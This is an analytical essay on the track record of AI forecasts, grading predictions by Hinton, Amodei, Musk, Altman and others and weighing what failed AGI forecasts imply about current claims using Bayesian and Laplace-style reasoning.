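The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures cited in the AI Forecast Ledger. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts their average pay in 2025 at $571,000. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

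But Hinton predicted that machines would be better than radiologists, which these figures don't quite measure. Hospitals could hire more people to deal with more scans even if a machine read scans better than a person. Gans separates the forecast about diagnosis from the advice to stop training radiologists, which went beyond Hinton's expertise. The advice was bad because diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. The forecast failed too, because most radiology models look for a single finding in a single type of image. Covering even a modest part of a day's work would mean switching between dozens of them.

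In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". Simon took a similar view of his own chess prediction, and Hinton's defence has the same weakness, because his advice to students depended on the timing.

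### Whose code did Amodei mean?

In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

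Fortune (2025) reported the first claim as 90% of "all the code produced" and said the prediction could kill thousands of jobs. Amodei had not said "all" or "produced". In the same answer, he said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as they had such work, but he expected it to eventually take over those tasks too.

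If he meant all the code that anyone writes, the forecast failed. The AI Forecast Ledger grades it as a miss, and Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) says that it "had failed utterly". Futurism's evidence is a poor fit, though, because it cites studies in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and a tool could do that while writing 90% of the code.

If he meant code at Anthropic, it is less clear whether the forecast came true. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads the company's programming tool Claude Code, said AI now generated "pretty much 100%" of its code. Cherny was speaking about the product he is responsible for, about four months after the deadline, so his remark doesn't establish what the share was in September 2025.

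A third reading is that Amodei meant the companies that had adopted such tools most heavily, but nobody seems to have published a figure for that group. For any group of companies, the figure would also depend on what is counted. AI's share of the lines first written may be much larger than its share of the lines that survive review, and a programmer may accept a suggestion and then rewrite half of it.

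His claim is ambiguous. He introduced it with "what we are finding is", which suggests he was generalising from Anthropic's own work. But the question was about AI's effect on employment in general, and he didn't limit his answer to his own company. Listeners could reasonably take it broadly, and on that reading he was wrong. The twelve-month claim is harder to fault because he said only that it "may" happen.

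### Agents and the automated intern

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. The AI Forecast Ledger calls the forecast a miss. Observer describes a more mixed year, in which web browsers with built-in agents struggled to attract users and a shopping service that OpenAI tested with Walmart disappointed, but agents for research and programming improved enormously. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether an agent that assists a programmer counts as having joined the workforce.

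In April 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, predicted that within a year companies would have virtual employees with their own memories, roles and passwords. A year later Futurism called him "dead wrong". It cited security failures and a study arguing that agents could never be reliable, but it didn't say how many companies use such employees. Clinton was also warning security staff about unsolved problems, and that warning may have been sound even if he had the date wrong.

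OpenAI says it has met one of its goals. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a plan to build a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, as The Decoder reported. Altman said at the time that the company might fail to reach this goal. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" the intern existed. The company defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

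Published data show that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent effort for each working day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company gives the agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced.

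Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) fairly objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, measured the results and graded them. The need for human intervention doesn't contradict the definition, which includes human direction, and real interns need supervision too. A bigger problem is that the definition mentions tasks that take a few days, while the figure on interventions covers only tasks of up to one working day. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded. It reports all this itself and calls its measurements preliminary. The claim may well be true, but only OpenAI has evaluated it.

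### The forecasts that have come due

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, has two clear misses. In 2019 he said that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, noted six years later that the promise had done little better than Hinton's. Musk also expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. He is now a year further on. Mint's *Quote of the Day* (2026) has him telling the World Economic Forum in January that "By the end of 2026, AI will surpass human intelligence." (Mint describes this sentence as seven words long. It has ten, so the quotation may not be exact.)

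| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: deep learning "is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021, or 2026 on his longer period | Missed at five years | Hinton; AI Forecast Ledger |
| Musk: "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Missed | Marcus |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, though coding agents spread | AI Forecast Ledger |
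| Amodei: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for all code, unclear for Anthropic's | AI Forecast Ledger; Futurism |
| Amodei: "may be" writing essentially all of it | March 2026 | Too hedged to fail | Nobody |
| Clinton: virtual employees in companies | April 2026 | Missed, on thin evidence | Futurism |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |

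The claims below are still open, and counting them as failures would be premature.

| Claim | Due |
|---|---|
| Musk, 2026: AI surpasses human intelligence | End of 2026 |
| Amodei, 2026: AI does most software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, 2025: AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Amodei, 2025: AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, able to do any remote work | March 2027 to March 2029 |
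| OpenAI, 2025: automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia: AI passes every human test | 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, 2025: AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |

In his best-known forecast, Amodei wrote in October 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026". That is the earliest date he thought possible, so the lack of such AI at the end of 2026 won't refute the forecast. Five months later, at the Council on Foreign Relations, he predicted that it would arrive in two to four years and said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident. If no such system exists by March 2029, he will have been wrong, but he gave that outcome a 20 to 30% chance.

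Altman's forecasts have been harder to check. In February 2025 he wrote that "Systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view" (quoted in Barfield 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). That statement gives no date, so it can't be proven wrong. By October he was calling the term AGI "hugely overloaded" and said he would rather aim for an automated researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The public can check whether OpenAI meets that date, but OpenAI will again define the goal.

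### Forecasts that were too low

Errors in the other direction get less attention. Most concern benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The first two rows of the table come from a 2021 contest for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI progress, describes the contest. The third row comes from an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The rest are the median forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey analysed by the research organisation Epoch AI.

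| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, school competition problems, June 2022 | about 13% | 50% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects, June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 14% | 33% (GPT-5.2) |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
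| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The superforecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any system would pass 20% on MATH, but the best one reached 50%. The forecasters for 2025 did better on benchmarks but predicted little more than half the actual revenue, even though half of them expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, which it did. But they overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

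Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also reports his own misses. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 as 53%, while the table gives 33%, probably because the two figures come from different versions or settings of the test. Both are more than double what the median expert expected.

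The largest miss Todd reports is in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those seven in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't yet validated it, and doing so could take years, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

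Experts have predicted AI milestones both too early and too late. In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school essay. By Scott Alexander's count in *Through a Glass Darkly*, their median date was too early for six milestones and too late for another six. When Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, the median date was too late for nine milestones and too early for none. Eight of the nine fell outside the range that respondents were 90% sure of. Some had been reached before the survey. For example, a program beat top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, reached five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

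The score of nine to nil makes the second group look more biased than it was. Alexander graded the survey about a year later, and its earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. Grading forecasts for the end of 2026 in October has the same problem, because a system can already have beaten a forecast but can't yet have fallen short of it. The eight results outside the 90% range are still a serious failure.

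Alexander suspects that many respondents name a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem instead of working out a date. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone moved three years further away. People who always say "about five years" will look right until shortly before the event, when they will look foolish.

Todd blames two mistakes for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is as big an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a system that seems to be improving slowly can pass most of a test soon afterwards.

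Results from two forecasting tournaments weaken the claim that everyone underestimates AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found no overall bias. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts in AI and other fields were about as accurate as superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. Individuals in neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Such rules suit questions about unlikely events or slow trends, and the tournament had many of these, but the result still gives no reason to trust an expert's hunch over a well-measured trend.

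### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

In April 2025 five researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI agents speed up AI research until machines surpass people during 2027. Few claims that AGI is near include intermediate steps that readers can check, as this one does. The researchers themselves first estimated that progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that to "more like 75%". Todd gives their latest estimate as 70 to 90%.

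At 65% of the expected pace, something due in two years takes a little over three years, and at 75% it takes two years and eight months. But this arithmetic can't give a new date for AGI, because progress in the scenario speeds up as agents take over more of the research. A small early delay could shrink or grow depending on whether that happens.

After AI 2027 was published, its authors first moved their dates for AGI later, to a range of 2029 to 2032 after a review in early 2026, according to Observer. They have since moved them earlier again. Critics can fairly say that a forecast that moves both ways within about a year is not very precise. But 2027 was only the authors' single most likely year, and they never thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by then. The most likely year can come well before the year by which the odds reach 50% if the forecast includes a long tail of later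 dates. The scenario also underestimated revenue, with the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Like OpenAI with its intern, these authors marked their own work. Their grade deserves somewhat more trust because it went against them.

### How the lists of failures are put together

Marcus centers his "AI Hype Hall of Fame" on Hinton's statement and also includes Musk's robotaxis. Both belong there because Musk named a number and a year, Hinton told people to change their careers, and neither prediction came true on time. Marcus also argued that AI would help scientists while people kept choosing the research goals. OpenAI described its own laboratory similarly in September 2026, writing that people still set its research priorities.

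Marcus's other examples are Amodei's and Clark's forecasts of AI at the level of a Nobel Prize winner. Neither forecast was due when he wrote in 2025, but he included them because he found them "absurd beyond words". He also says that Amodei "promised" such AI as early as 2026, although Amodei had said only that it could come then. The essay opens with a quotation about not training scientists, which Marcus explains is a composite that nobody said. He doesn't say how he chose his examples, and a hall of fame for hype would leave out both forecasts that came true and sceptics' mistakes. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 the kind of progress in mathematics that AI has since made, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

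The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lets visitors filter entries by "closed (falsified)" or "open", but has no category for predictions that came true. Every closed entry is therefore a failure, however good the forecasters were. The archive also includes the *Life* quotation that Minsky said was made up.

The AI Forecast Ledger includes successes, but it focuses on the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims get more attention than cautious ones. Its rules can also miss the point of a statement. For example, it graded Hinton on the number of radiologists, and it counts AI's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as a success for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Someone can win such a bet despite having thought the event unlikely, as long as they thought it more likely than the other side did.

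These lists can show that a particular person was wrong, but not how often AI leaders are wrong, because nobody has collected all their forecasts. Todd instead offers a rule of thumb that things company leaders said would happen in six months mostly happened in six to eighteen months. He based it on examples he selected himself, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The rule also doesn't cover forecasts about events years away.

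### Benchmarks, products, jobs and AGI

The accuracy of recent forecasts seems to vary by type of claim. Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores have tended to be too low. But high scores are not enough to predict when AI will do a whole job. Epoch AI notes that one test of AI research skills consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code.

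Predictions about products have done badly when they depended on people outside the company. Robotaxis need permission from regulators, and virtual employees need firms willing to hire them. OpenAI's intern works inside the company, which decides how to use it and what counts as success. Three or four cases can't establish a pattern, but Altman gives a similar explanation for his own errors. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong* reports that after GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected software businesses to be "up for grabs right away", and that in August 2026 he said "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" because the economy has so much inertia. He was talking about how fast people adopt AI, so his admission is weak evidence about how fast AI improves.

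Job losses have so far come more slowly than forecast. In June 2025 Altman warned that whole categories of jobs could vanish. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, an article in The Decoder, reports that by May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong", because he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. It also reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, has found no major shifts in the jobs most exposed to AI. The article says Amodei has softened his position too, citing his recent argument that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and produce far more. But he made nearly the same argument at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, when he also warned that AI would eventually take over the remaining tasks. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within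 one to five years, a period that has not yet ended.

Very few of the dates that company leaders have given for AGI have passed since 2019. Musk's deadline of 2025 is the clearest failure, and he has moved it to the end of 2026. Most of the other dates fall between 2027 and 2035.

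## Does a record of failed forecasts show that today's are wrong?

Critics who cite the old forecasts usually argue by induction. They reason that earlier claims of imminent AGI failed, that today's claims are of the same kind, and that today's will therefore probably fail too. Muehlhauser had come across a version of this argument and read the early forecasts partly to see whether it held up. Because the argument is inductive, its conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Its strength depends on how closely today's claims resemble the old ones.

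People cite the record of failed forecasts both to dismiss announcements that AGI is near and to conclude that it is far off. The record is a much better reason to dismiss the announcements than to conclude anything about AGI itself.

### How many forecasts have failed

Every forecast of human-level AI that was firm enough to fail and whose date has passed did fail, but many forecasts haven't reached their dates. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI that Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and only 15 of those had failed by 2012. More have failed since. In an edited version of the collection, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date at which AI becomes more likely than not is 2037, so about half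 of those forecasts are still open.

The collection is also small. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, counted around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, "of varying levels of quality". The paper also lists 19 surveys of opinion, the earliest from 1972.

Few of the early failed forecasts were strictly claims that AGI was near. Simon's forecast was for twenty years and Minsky's was for a generation. John McCarthy's timeline was shorter, if Moravec was right that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Failed twenty-year forecasts are still relevant to a three-year forecast, because both require judging how much work remains. But someone who predicts AGI in three years is claiming that most of the work is finished, which other people can check more easily than a twenty-year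 forecast.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala reduced each forecast to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave even odds. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, they used that date unchanged. The resulting dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years after the forecast, which appeared in 21 of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 failed forecasts had a similar pattern.

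One explanation is that this distance suits the forecaster, because AI that is twenty years away makes today's research seem important, but nobody can prove the forecast wrong until late in the forecaster's career. Another is the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* formulated in 2007. It holds that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death, about 17% would have fallen in that window. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* also concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

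Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor forecasts because research on expertise finds that experts do well at repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the arrival of AGI gets that feedback. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examined five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's criticism of AI. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

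The best-known result of the 2012 paper, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable forecasts, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The authors had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecast was made, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. It could describe an expert who gave no reasons, or a non-expert who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong redid the analysis with four groups:

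| Group | Forecasts of AI in 10–25 years | Forecasts of AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a preference for forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group except "everyone else", though he called the data incredibly sparse. The groups now look different, and people who work on AGI are the most optimistic, perhaps because people who expect a project to succeed are more likely to join it.

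Forecasters' optimism may not have changed much over time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds a correlation of only 0.13 between the date of a forecast and how many years away it put AI, although most of the forecasts come from a decade or two. Six forecasts from before 1980 were more optimistic. All gave less than the overall median of 30 years, which AI Impacts (2015) calculates would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. But a larger early survey was no more optimistic than later forecasts. AI Impacts also finds that surveys give dates about a decade later than voluntary public statements. People who expect AI soon seem more inclined to say so in public, which makes the field's record look more optimistic than its members were.

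If people say "twenty years" whatever the state of the technology, their forecasts are no evidence of when AGI will arrive, but several of today's claims don't fit this pattern. Company leaders have been giving two to five years, which is short enough that a failed forecast could embarrass them while they are still in charge. Kurzweil has kept the same date for his Turing test forecast since 1999, so the remaining time has shrunk from thirty years to three.

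### What a bad record does to a forecaster's word

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI is near, and then the head of an AI company announces that it is. Suppose also that the executive would have a 95% chance of announcing this if AGI were near and an 80% chance if it weren't. In 1,000 situations with these odds, AGI would be near in 50, and the executive would make the announcement in 47.5 of them. The executive would also make it in 760 of the 950 situations in which AGI was not near. The announcement would therefore be right in 47.5 cases out of 807.5, or 5.9%, so hearing it should raise the listener's estimate by less than one percentage point.

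The likelihood ratio here is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.2. Suppose the listener then finds evidence that is six times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. The odds start at 1 to 19 and become 6 to 19, a probability of 24%. The evidence is just as strong when an unreliable speaker points it out, as long as the listener can check it.

A bad record therefore makes testimony uninformative without making the claim false. An announcement would be evidence that AGI is not near only if the likelihood ratio were below 1, meaning that speakers made the announcement more readily when AGI was far off. A company whose research had stalled might do that to attract investors, but past failures alone don't show that any company does. With the numbers above, a company's silence would be more informative than its announcement and should lower the listener's probability from 5% to 1.3%.

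The old forecasts show how readily people say AGI is near when it isn't. To judge today's forecasts, we would also need to know how readily people would say so if it were near, which nobody knows because nobody has observed such a period.

The 0.80 may also be too high, because experts made few such claims in the two decades after 1973. If people announce that AGI is near in only half of the periods when it is far off, hearing the announcement should raise a 5% probability that it is near to about 9%. The claim is stronger evidence when it comes from a field that has learned to be careful than from one that never stopped making such claims. But critics can reply that many of the people making the claim today run companies and never learned to be careful.

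Several announcements could in principle be persuasive together even if each is weak evidence. Ten announcements with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise a probability of 5% to about 25% if the speakers had formed their opinions independently. But executives follow one another's results and compete for the same investors, so their opinions aren't independent and the real effect would be much smaller.

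### Seventy years without AGI

The absence of AGI is evidence in its own right, separate from the failed forecasts. Even if nobody had ever predicted anything, researchers would still have worked on AI for 70 years, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field, without building AGI. (This assumes that no existing system qualifies.)

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. After 70 years without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next year is therefore 1/72,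 or about 1.4%.

The chance of ten more years without AGI is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 71/72 × 72/73 × ... × 80/81, which cancels to 71/81, or 88%. That leaves a 12% chance of AGI within ten years. On this rule, critics are right that a claim of AGI within a decade will probably fail, but 12% is too high for them to treat the possibility as negligible.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule, applied to 64 years without AGI, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, which Davidson thinks is much too high. The rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. We would know that research projects this ambitious rarely succeed so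 quickly even without 70 years of failure to build AGI.

The early figures also depend on the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% instead of 91%, and with monthly trials it is 99%. The choice hardly matters now, since the chance for the ten years from 2026 is 11% with ten-year trials and 12.5% with monthly ones. Davidson made the same point in the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a shorter version of his report. He added that the choice stops mattering only after so long that, under Laplace's rule, AGI would very probably exist already.

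Whether one counts years or effort matters much more. Suppose each year of work by one researcher is a trial, and researchers do as much work in the next decade as in the whole history of the field. Laplace's rule then gives about a 50% chance of AGI within the decade. When Davidson changed only the definition of a trial, the rule's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 ranged from 14% to 71%.

In Davidson's own model, the user chooses the chance of success in the first trial. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should change the estimate, if that chance was 1/*N*, the chance in the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). He favours first-trial values between 1/1,000 and 1/100 for a calendar year, with 1/300 as his central estimate. The table applies his formula to the 70 years up to 2026.

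| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within ten years | Fall in the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12% | 97% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 8% | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 6% | 41% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 3% | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 1% | 7% |

The last column measures how much 70 years of failure should change someone's mind. Someone who expected AGI almost immediately should change their mind a lot, while someone who always thought it would be hard should change it very little. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a very low chance of AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts that chance below about 5% must have started out expecting AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

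Counting research effort or computing power instead of calendar years raises Davidson's estimates too. With central settings, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if each calendar year counts as a trial, 8% if each 1% increase in the total work done by researchers does, and 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system does. Research and computing power have been growing quickly, so the last two definitions put many more trials into the coming years. Davidson chose weights by intuition, giving 30% to each of the three methods and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built, and got 8%. Other settings that he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

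One of his examples in the online discussion shows how failed forecasts affect an optimist's credibility. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and an 80% chance that Laplace's rule was right. By 2020 that person should have been more than 90% sure that AGI was impossible, because Laplace's rule implied that it would very probably have arrived by then. If they had instead assumed that AGI, if possible, had only a 1 in 100 chance of arriving in the first year, their confidence that it was impossible would have risen to just 29%. The failure of Simon's and Minsky's timetables is therefore strong evidence against their view of how easy AI would be, but it gives people who never held that view little reason to revise their own.

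A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, thought the model was useless because AGI has no clear first trial and nobody could sensibly assign a trial a probability. Davidson defends the model by arguing that the trials needn't be real. He compared it with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The step-by-step model gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades the two models' estimates were within a factor of two of each other.

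A more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out how good current AI systems are. He warned in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. AI has improved enormously since, so the same omission could now make the figures too low.

### Coffee and the volcano

Scott Alexander discusses a weaker form of the induction in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The argument is that people once feared coffee would cause terrible problems, and coffee was fine, so AI will be fine. He compares this to saying that because someone was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish, AI must also be a fish.

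Alexander looks for a better argument behind this one. One possibility is that most technologies turn out well, but people make the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Another is that the world never ends, but the same people also cite predictions that many would die, and some predictions of that kind have come true. He notices that his own side does something similar. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who warns about advanced AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. This example shows that a confident expert can be wrong, which hardly anyone denies.

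Alexander thinks such an example could still be useful as a reminder of many similar cases. But people can list ignored dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, as easily as false alarms. The reminder is only sound if false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has shown this. An example is also weaker evidence when the speaker went looking for it. Someone looking for reasons to think Russia will win a war can compare a hundred things and is bound to find one that favours Russia, so a listener learns almost nothing when that person says Russia has good tanks. The same applies to the archive of failed AI predictions, which had no category for successes.

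The best reply to Alexander is that the failed AGI forecasts, unlike his coffee example, came from the same field as today's forecasts and answered the same question. Some also came from people who are still making forecasts. Good postponed his date by sixteen years, and Musk has replaced one missed deadline with another. A reader of Astral Codex Ten remarked that people who argue by analogy should at least choose close analogies, and it is hard to find a closer one for an AGI forecast than an earlier AGI forecast. Critics also can't be leaving out successful forecasts of AGI's arrival, because none has yet come true. But they can leave out cases of the opposite mistake, in which someone said AI wouldn't manage a task and it soon did.

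This reply works best against particular people. Musk's missed deadline is a good reason to give less weight to his next one, and the same applies to a group whose members share a method that has failed. The reply is much weaker against people who used to be sceptical. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by the AI Futures Project, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance in 2018 that machines would match people by 2040, which the post takes to mean a median date of about 2070. He later helped write the scenario in which they do so during 2027. He may be wrong, but he has not always said that AGI is a few years away.

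Alexander's earlier essay on Astral Codex Ten, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), is about the people who are usually right. A security guard hears noises every night, and it is always the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" painted on it would do equally well. On a volcanic island, honest scientists sometimes raise false alarms, while others secretly consult a rock that says the volcano isn't erupting. The queen punishes the false alarms and promotes the scientists who follow the rock. After five hundred years the volcano gives every sign of erupting, all her advisers tell her not to worry, and everyone dies. (Alexander gives the volcano a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, so the chance of at least one eruption in five hundred years is 39%.)

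Alexander accepts that the rock is usually right. He objects that the experts seem to confirm it but add no information. A listener who starts out 99.9% sure and then hears several experts agree may become 99.999% sure without realising the experts are using the same rule of thumb.

A sceptic's perfect record on AGI can be almost as uninformative as an enthusiast's poor one. Anyone who has said since 1956 that AGI wouldn't arrive in the next few years has been right so far, even if they never looked at the evidence. Suppose a sceptic says "not soon" 99% of the time when AGI is far off and 90% of the time when it is near. A listener who thought there was a 5% chance that AGI was near should lower that to about 4.6% after hearing the sceptic. Sceptics who explain what today's systems can't do give listeners evidence they can weigh separately from the sceptics' record.

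One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that following the rock can be sensible when responding to an alarm can itself do harm. If a nursing home evacuates before a hurricane, the move will almost certainly kill some residents who would have lived if they had stayed and the storm had missed. That is a good reason to be cautious about evacuating, but it doesn't make the hurricane less likely.

### Choosing the cases to compare

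The inference from past failures also depends on which past cases count as similar, known as the reference class. Every dated forecast of AGI that has come due has failed, but forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021 have more often been too low than too high. A sceptic can cite nuclear fusion, which has long been described as thirty years away, and an optimist can cite powered flight, which was eventually achieved.

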